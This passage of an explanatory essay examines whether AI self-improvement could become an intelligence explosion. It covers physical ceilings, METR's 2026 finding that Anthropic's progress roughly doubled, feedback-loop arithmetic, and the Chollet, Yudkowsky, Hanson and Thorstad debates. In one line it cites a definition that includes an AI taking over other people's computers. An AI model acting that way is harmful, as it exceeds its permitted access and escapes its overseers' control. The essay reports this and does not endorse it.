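Training runs could become shorter, however. In an example from Eth and Davidson, researchers make training 30 times as efficient. They use part of the gain to train three times as fast and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computing. Each new model is then better and quicker to train, though it improves less than if the whole gain had gone into effective computing. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

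Ord's theorem establishes what a loop can do in theory, but it has limited practical importance. Growth from 1 to 3 million in 15 months would be dangerous with or without a vertical asymptote. Ord notes that AI could be dangerous even without a change in the curve's shape. If it sped up research by a constant factor of ten, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

His analysis also makes an explosion harder to recognise. An ability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would stay finite at every date if that pattern continued, even though its curve would seem to head for infinity. Measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether a process reaches infinity, because that depends on its whole future course.

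Even an infinite value may be unremarkable. If a program's average time between mistakes rises to infinity, it has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean complete reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses, but the system could still lack other abilities, such as creativity.

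### Phases and ceilings

If generation times have a minimum and each cycle multiplies ability by about the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and cycles get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Cycles reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
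4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off, as on the logistic curve.

The process therefore reaches its speed limit and its level limit at different times. Someone who saw growth settle down after the acceleration might think the ceiling was close, when the cycles had only stopped getting shorter. If each cycle instead added a fixed amount, growth in the third phase would be linear.

Ord complains that people often picture an explosion that ends only at perfect intelligence. He lists several ceilings, most of which are lower:

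- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- The available matter and energy are limited. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and reaching others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
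- Some skills may need training data that nobody can collect in time.
- The process may stall earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it.

A system could also become too large or complex to improve, as Good suspected of very large brains. The limits on chips, algorithms and data apply only until someone finds an alternative. For example, a calculated limit on neural networks could be real but would apply only to systems that still used them.

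### How far away the physical limits are

Few researchers have tried to quantify these ceilings. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much further three feedback loops could go. In the software loop, AI writes better software. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, which resembles the factories that build factories, AI and robots build more chips.

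They measure headroom in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. The table combines their figures with Forethought's rough estimates of the delays and of the chance that each loop would accelerate by itself.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹³ times |
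| Chip technology | Many months to put new designs into production | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ times on Earth, 10¹⁴ times with all the Sun's energy |

The software figure starts from the human brain. Davidson and colleagues put a person's lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ calculations. They guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6, which did not yet exist, with about 10²⁹. If the two kinds of calculation are equally useful, the brain learns about 100,000 times as efficiently as GPT-6 would. They multiply this by another 10⁴ to 10¹² because the brain is probably far from the best possible learner, given that people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build brains from living cells. The result is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, with a midpoint of 10¹³ on a logarithmic scale.

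If the comparison with computer calculations is fair, the brain is an existing example of the first 100,000-fold gain, but there is no example of the rest. Forethought's paper gives 10¹³ in its summary and about 10¹² in the main text, though this difference is small compared with the uncertainty.

The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis in physics. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and it allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per calculation, a chip could do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, so their efficiency could rise by a factor of about three million, but only by a factor of about 200 with the current type of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit.

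Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. They suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people use now. Together, these increases would allow chip production to grow by a factor of 300,000. Collecting all the Sun's energy from space would multiply that by about another billion.

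Davidson and colleagues call their paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and accept that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reached a physical limit.

Even so, the estimates are large compared with what a dangerous acceleration would need. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate takes about 8.5 doublings of software efficiency, or a gain of about 360 times, which is well within the 100,000-fold gap between the brain and the assumed GPT-6. A physical cap is therefore unlikely to prevent such a speed-up, but a shortage of experiments or data could.

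High physical limits also don't mean AI would reach them quickly. Eth and Davidson point out that r must fall to zero at the limit, where no amount of research helps, but nobody knows how soon it would drop below 1. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves rapidly by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows down. Progress speeds up again only after AI has automated the design and production of chips, which at first takes much longer.

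## AI research at a frontier laboratory in 2026

The software loop assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Neither was true of any AI company in 2026. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, people still directed the research, and the supply of chips kept growing. Anthropic is still a good place to look for the early stages of the loop, because an outside group has measured how quickly its models improve.

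### METR's study of Anthropic

The measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and figures for spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

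Anthropic tracks its progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

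Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own warnings that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

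The estimate also relies on models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

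In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter redrew METR's chart in several ways. On METR's trend line, the index now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. But the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger type of model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against the explanation that there was only a jump. The distinction matters for forecasts because moving to a larger type of model gives a one-time gain, while a steeper trend keeps adding to the gain.

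Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, using its right to keep non-public information out of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

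### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

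The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that one such cause is the introduction of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much with the research. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year but a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from the same method later.

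This explanation fits the size of the change and would also explain why each company sped up only once. If it is right, Anthropic's progress should settle on a steeper straight line until the method stops producing gains. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve. One year of scores from a few models is too little data to distinguish the two explanations.

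Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a different objection to the 80% figure. METR ruled out training compute, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power in proportion. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

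software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. On this account, AI labour explains less than half of the acceleration.

Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, so the argument is only as strong as that inference. The extra computing power matters for the self-improvement loop because AI did not make the chips that provide it. They come from outside the loop, like the "vitamins", the parts that the lunar factory would have to import from Earth.

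### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the rate of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Her estimate has three steps:

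1. A model's ability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of its software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to make up the whole difference, so it must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. For example, if software used to provide half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
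2. Improving software takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that both are about equally important, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling software progress then takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the new pace, each further improvement is harder to find, which raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times.

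She compares this to every researcher doing ten days of work each day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

The second step is the least certain, because Whitfill and Wu could not establish from their data how well labour can replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, labour alone could produce at most a twofold speed-up, so a speed-up of 2.5 or 3 times would also require more experiments. METR's result is therefore evidence that either labour can replace experiments fairly well or Anthropic ran many more of them. If experiments grew at the same rate as labour, as Tadepalli supposes, the researchers would need to be only two or three times as productive.

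Direct evidence about productivity is poor. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in its review of the company's February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging such gains accurately.

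Technical workers surveyed by METR gave much lower estimates. The median respondent put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times and the increase in speed at 3 times (METR, May 2026). METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because most of METR's respondents wouldn't have had access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

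Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added 8 times as much code per day to its products and systems as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled productivity. His calculation assumes a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

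### Why a doubled rate is not yet a self-sustaining loop

Suppose people working without AI make one unit of progress a month. Each unit makes the company's AI slightly better at research, which leads to another half a unit. That half leads to a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the multiplication factor k is only 0.5. If the people stopped working, progress would fade. Chicago Pile-1 behaved this way before it reached its threshold.

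The table applies this simple model to METR's estimates, assuming that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in every row. The last column shows how many times stronger the feedback would have to be for k to reach 1.

| Rate of progress, compared with before | Rate if AI were the only cause | k | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
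| 3 times | 2.6 times | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

Before METR's study appeared, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to set off an intelligence explosion. In this model, that means k is between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI speeds up progress by only 11 to 25%. METR's lowest figure is roughly consistent with this, but the threshold is much closer under its central estimate. If AI caused only half of the doubling, as Tadepalli's argument suggests, k would be about 0.33 and the feedback would have to triple to reach the threshold.

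In practice, k changes over time. Better models raise it by helping more with research, and harder problems lower it. METR's figure measures how much AI helps now, but the loop's future depends on how much more the next model will help than the current one.

Even staying at the doubled rate takes more and more help from AI. Suppose software efficiency used to double every six months, and each doubling of total research yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which is the central estimate Forethought cites. Research effort had to grow about 3.2-fold a year to sustain the old pace, and must grow about 10-fold a year to sustain twice that pace. If people and chips still supply the old 3.2-fold growth, AI has to multiply research effort by another 3.2 every year. If AI adds only labour, and labour matters as much as experiments, its contribution to labour must grow 10-fold a year.

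The available figures conflict on whether that is happening. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the gain in October that they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that took four months, it equals 8-fold growth a year, which is nearly enough to sustain the new pace. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That growth would be far too slow.

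### Who chooses the work

The simple model also leaves out how people and AI divide the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few contributions on its own. This is the weak recursion Ball saw in the study. He notes that people still specify the tasks and that the computing power used to run AI systems is growing, so some of the additional help may come from spending more on AI rather than from better models.

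The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the current process "lossy self-improvement". Models have become central to their own development, but friction reduces each gain. An agent may take an hour to write an experiment that used to take a week, but the experiment may then have to wait until chips are available, or until someone has time to decide whether its result matters.

A trial suggests that this last kind of judgement is still difficult for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since trained more capable models. Still, a loop that ran without people would need AI to pass tests like this one, because a mistaken conclusion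 in one round would misdirect the next.

AI is doing more of the work, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models were used to make these ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

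In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks are misleading. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, which excludes much of researchers' untidy work. Naam compares the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time with the lengths predicted by extrapolating METR's time horizon and by AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress. Between June and October, the actual length grew much more slowly than either predicted.

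This is probably the best evidence against reading too much into METR's index, which also covers only well-specified tasks. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Both results could also be right, since an assistant that can't finish a long project alone may still save a researcher hours every day. Such help would speed up research until the work left to people became the main delay.

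### Extrapolating from one change of speed

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. It also warned that progress could accelerate further.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the study as a sign that little time is left. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts "full RSI", by which he means a loop that no longer depends on people, less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads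 to superintelligence within a year.

Both writers use the word "naive" deliberately. Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong, the loop could hit a bottleneck, or the companies could stop. Cotra's forecast also depends on a large condition. METR measured a single change, from one roughly steady rate of progress to another about twice as high. The measurements so far are consistent with the new rate continuing, which would bring six years of progress at the old pace over the next three years. They are also consistent with the rate doubling again each year, to 4, 8 and 16 times the old one, which would bring 28 years' worth.

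Todd's extrapolation has a similar weakness. The share of work that Claude leads can't rise above 100%, and the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months shows how quickly Claude took over tasks it could already do or almost do. It is much weaker evidence about the judgement that the authors in the trial found lacking.

However, recent forecasting errors favour Mowshowitz. He notes that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's public statements were also too cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, but in the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated a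 speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. The threshold is an early warning. The mathematics of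 the loop doesn't change at a factor of 2, and k could still be well below 1 when a company crosses it.

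## What the cases share and where the analogies mislead about AI

The table compares the cases, with AI in the last row.

| What grows | What feeds it | Generation time | What stops it | Cap, compared with the start | Can it raise its own cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from a room fire | Wood and air | Seconds to minutes | Lack of air, then lack of wood | About 80 times its size after one minute, with one open door | Only by damage, such as a broken window |
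| Neutrons in a bomb | Uranium | 10 nanoseconds | The core blows apart | About 10²⁴ times | No |
| Lunar factories | Soil, sunlight and imported parts | 1 year | Lack of imports or room | 3.4 billion times, if they need no imports | Yes, by making the imported parts |
| Bacteria in a flask | Sugar | 20 minutes at best | The sugar runs out | 100 times each day | One population in twelve did, by evolving to eat citrate |
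| Fitness of those bacteria | Useful mutations | A few hours | Nothing yet, but gains have become very slow | No cap found | Unknown |
| Speed of a compiler | Its own list of optimisations | About a minute | It has applied the whole list | 1.5 times | No |
| Transistors on a chip | Research and better design tools | About 2 years per doubling | Rising research costs and the size of atoms | At least 32 million times | Yes, but people do the redesigning |
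| World population | Food and inventions | About 25 years | People choose to have fewer children | About 2,000 times since 10,000 BC | Yes, through inventions |
| Efficiency of AI software | Human and AI research, chips and data | About 3 months to train a model | Unknown | Perhaps 10¹³ times, but very uncertain | Partly |

Each of these processes feeds its output back into itself, and none has grown without limit. They have little else in common. Their caps range from 1.5 to about 10²⁴ times the starting level, and the bomb has both the shortest generation time and the highest cap.

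Some caps were also easier to predict than others. Engineers can calculate the limit of a fire from the size of the door, because a fire doesn't change how it burns. Predictions were much worse for processes that changed as they grew. A calculation from the glucose supply would have missed the citrate that the bacteria evolved to use, and the hyperbolic curve put the cap on their fitness too low. Von Foerster's curve was wrong in the other direction, with the world's population reaching infinity in 2026. AI research also changes as it grows, so an estimate of its cap could be badly wrong in either direction.

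### The argument at its strongest

People often make the argument from bounded processes by listing examples. One commenter in an online debate about AI wrote that "nothing really fooms more than briefly", citing bombs and supernovas, which blow themselves apart, and bacteria, which run out of food, water, space or oxygen. The commenter expected AI to run short of computing power, robots or data in the same way, and to need laboratories the size of mountains before it far exceeded human ability.

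In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Newman imagines a company that spends its profits on research, which makes its products cheaper and its profits larger, until it manufactures everything on Earth and expands to other planets. No real company has done this, because a dollar of research may return less than a dollar. For example, if a company spends $10 million a year on manufacturing and $5 million on research that makes the process 3% more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year, and the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself.

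In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argues that recursive self-improvement is common. Better robots can build better robots, a larger empire can conquer more land, and a richer investor earns more to invest. But these systems also meet bottlenecks, diminishing returns and resistance from their surroundings, so he thinks they improve linearly or along an S-curve. His main example is science, perhaps the closest thing to a self-improving AI that anyone can observe. In his view, physicists made about as much progress between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes much of the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

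Thorstad gives the most careful version, because he explains why growth should slow. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish go first. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Replacing the researchers with AI doesn't bring back the easy discoveries. Progress is also limited by its slowest step, and some steps are near physical limits. For example, the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

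Thorstad also puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. Their prediction requires growth to keep accelerating until machines exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice, and a few suggestive considerations are not enough to support that.

Two features the cases share make a stronger argument for a cap than the list of cases does. A self-feeding process depends on things it doesn't produce, and needs more of them as it grows. Each further gain also tends to take more effort and resources, until the gains are too small to sustain the next round. AI research depends on chips, data, electricity and experiments, and researchers have already made many of the easy discoveries. An intelligence explosion would need all of these inputs to keep up for many rounds, and a shortage of any one could slow progress.

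### A cap can be high

The argument shows that a cap exists, which hardly anyone disputes. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, later published as a book, Yudkowsky accepted that physics limits how much computing hardware anyone can build and what it can do. He said this would not affect his prediction if the limits were very high compared with human brains.

Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* describes someone who reasons that a supernova has only finite energy, so a flame-retardant suit should be enough protection. Yudkowsky calls this "bounded, therefore harmless". A related mistake, "precedented, therefore harmless", is to argue that because people already manage hydrogen bombs, which also fuse light elements, they could manage a supernova too. Yudkowsky thinks Chollet makes this second mistake when he compares AI with robots, empires and investments. Feedback loops may be ordinary, but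 some are much faster than others.

Yudkowsky finds a similar gap in Chollet's argument about learning. Chollet points out that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human intelligence, and concludes that nobody can make a mind much smarter by improving the brain alone. Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience, but argues that it doesn't follow that a mind needs a lot of experience, or needs it for so long that progress becomes slow.

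Thorstad's argument doesn't depend on either fallacy. He argues that claims of growth by several orders of magnitude need strong evidence, and he allows that progress a little beyond current knowledge might face no serious obstacle. His argument doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration, such as the tenfold speed-up Chan and colleagues calculated, which could still matter a great deal.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving". It cites theoretical work suggesting that today's kind of model can't improve without limit by training on its own output. To keep improving, it would need a continuing supply of outside data, computing power or experience, or a different design. But AI companies have such a supply, so this result is little help in predicting where their progress will have to stop.

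One system's cap may not apply to the next. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that different explosions might end at different levels. When a fire goes out, nobody tries to find a better way to keep it burning, but if one company's models stopped improving, its rivals would probably try other designs.

### Growth that has lasted

The list of processes that stopped is also selective. It leaves out life, which began with molecules that copied themselves and has kept going for billions of years. Newman's point that the Earth has survived every process so far is weak because nobody would be here to make it if one of them had destroyed the Earth.

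Yudkowsky's main counterexample to Chollet is the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially in recent history. Such growth requires every essential input to keep up or people to find ways around any shortages. In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but not with his view of science. Barak thinks scientific progress has accelerated because its results help scientists make further progress. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and engineers use quantum physics to build better computers.

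The economy shows that self-feeding growth can last, but it is weak evidence that such growth can be fast, since an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear. He blames bureaucracy and thinks a single, well-coordinated AI would avoid the problem, but he gives no evidence that bureaucracy was the main cause.

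Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, the gains look linear partly because the rating scale is logarithmic. It is less clear that the measures used for the other three understate progress in this way.

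### Using less and buying more

A calculation based only on the supply of a resource assumes that the process will always use it the same way. Yudkowsky observes that the world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. Farmers found more land and got more grain from each field. In AI, better software can similarly get more out of each chip.

AI companies can also buy more chips. The online definition in *Intelligence explosion* also includes an AI that uses its abilities to take over other people's computers. In the mathematical model by Jafari and colleagues, computing power, data, energy and capital can all expand, within physical limits.

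This weakens the comparison with fire less than it may seem, because when one company buys chips that another would have bought, the world has no more chips than before. A single AI company can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for a while, but the AI industry as a whole cannot.

Automating research doesn't free up much money for chips, either. Newman cites an estimate that staff account for 18% of the cost of training a leading model. If AI did their work for nothing, the same budget would buy only about 22% more computing power. To buy much more than that, a company would have to earn more from its models or persuade investors that it will.

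### Harm before the cap

Like the room fire, AI could start causing serious harm far below its cap. Newman accepts that AI would have profound effects even if it stopped improving when only somewhat better than people.

Barak adds that AI doesn't need to be highly intelligent to be dangerous. People already build technology whose behaviour they can't fully predict, and he thinks there is a real chance they will eventually build something that destroys humanity. He would rather researchers study how to keep computer systems within set limits than treat them as a new species.

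However, the comparisons with heat and neutrons make AI look more dangerous than it need be. Enough heat always burns, but the effects of a more capable AI also depend on what it tries to do, who controls it and what it can access. Predicting harm therefore requires evidence about these things as well as about the AI's abilities.

### What the word "explosion" suggests

The comparison with bombs can also mislead people who expect AI to accelerate. In 2008, Yudkowsky warned that nobody could count on having time to react. He pointed out that the number of neutrons in a sphere of plutonium can double in a tenth of a second, and that computers, like neutrons, already work much faster than human thought.

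Ten generations of fission in a nuclear bomb take 100 nanoseconds. A computer chip works that fast, but AI research is far slower. Training ten leading models one after another, at three months each, takes two and a half years.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might then be 50 times as fast, because experiments would hold the researchers back. This is close to the 45 times implied by the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, in which progress rises with the 0.55 power of labour. But with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the rate would at most double. The plutonium example can't be used to tell which figure is right, because a nuclear chain reaction doesn't depend on running experiments.

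The word "explosion" also suggests a fixed threshold. A bomb's designers can calculate what it takes to bring k above 1, but in AI research k changes with each new model. It could rise above 1 for a few rounds and then fall back below it, which would cause a burst of progress but not necessarily a long explosion.

A third difference is that AI research continues to improve only if someone or something can tell good changes from bad ones. A nuclear chain reaction continues without any such check, because a neutron either splits a nucleus or it doesn't.

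Yudkowsky's reply relies heavily on the speed of AlphaGo Zero, which overtook the best human Go players in three days. He saw no strong reason why a more general AI couldn't overtake people at reasoning and science in the same way. The example shows that machines can quickly pass the best human performance, so human ability is not a natural cap. But the rules of Go determine who wins, so AlphaGo Zero got a correct result from each of the millions of games it played. A company that tries a new research method may wait months for a result, and its researchers may then disagree about what it means.

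Defenders of an intelligence explosion have also misread history. Thorstad gives the example of Bostrom, who supposed that AI systems had been doubling in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If so, each improvement must have made the next one easier to find. Under that assumption, intelligence in Bostrom's model grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18. But research on chips grew 18-fold while Moore's law held, so the effort was not constant. Thorstad adds that nobody would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022, although the number of transistors on the best chips grew by that factor.

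Thorstad has a similar objection to Chalmers, who noted that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Chalmers took this to suggest that small gains in ability lead to large gains in what people can design. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available, so it is little evidence that the pattern would continue through many rounds of improvement.

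### Hanson and Yudkowsky on choosing comparisons

Many of these disagreements are about which past events AI resembles. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how anyone could decide this.

Hanson thought that people always use abstractions to think about new things, so the question is whether an abstraction suits the purpose. An abstraction keeps some features of a thing and leaves out others. People consider a hammer's weight and size when working out how hard it is to carry, but its length and whether it conducts electricity when deciding if it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm. Similarity also depends on the purpose, since a mask of the same colour is similar to the hammer for decorating a wall but not for packing a toolbox.

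He also thought abstractions were far too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. He preferred the abstractions used in growth economics, because thousands of researchers had compared them with data over decades. In those terms, growth suddenly sped up with the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry, and machine intelligence could speed it up again.

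Yudkowsky replied that grouping these events together nearly settled the argument in advance. Someone who puts self-improving AI in the same group as farming will expect it to spread through the whole economy, as farming did. He preferred to reason from causes. A person might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, but someone who knows how the poison affects nerves could predict this without ever having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky thought only reasoning from causes could deal with something really new, such as the first living thing, which didn't resemble anything before it.

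Past data may also fit several descriptions of a trend equally well. Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law describes how chips improve with time, with investment or with how much thinking researchers do. All three increased together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which description is right. Their predictions would differ if the researchers ran on the chips and became faster every year.

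Hanson answered that he had already used a standard growth model to study an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had taken Moore's law as given in this model and left out minds that think faster than people. Hanson replied that standard models combine the number of workers, their speed and their training into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky didn't think a hundred times as many people could replace a hundred times as many years of work.

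Hanson's demand for testing is a good defence against stories that merely sound plausible. He repeats it in *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls the lack of testing his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. Yudkowsky's causal reasoning was hard to test, since he doubted that any mathematics could predict the path of an explosion. But he did say it would count somewhat against him if an AI became good at many tasks and improved fairly smoothly through researchers' continued work, perhaps up to average human ability. Progress up to 2026 has looked more like this than like the sudden jump he expected.

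However, Hanson's standard also counts against the argument from fires and bombs. "Self-feeding processes" is an abstraction too, and it performs badly on the cases in the table. Knowing that a process feeds itself doesn't show whether its cap is 1.5 times the starting level or 10²⁴ times, or whether reaching it will take a microsecond or ten thousand years.

Hanson himself has used comparisons that need the same test. In 2010, he argued that no brilliant theory could suddenly produce a vastly better city, because a city works well only if people get thousands of details right. He expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason. He may be right, but the comparison alone doesn't show that minds depend on details the way cities do.

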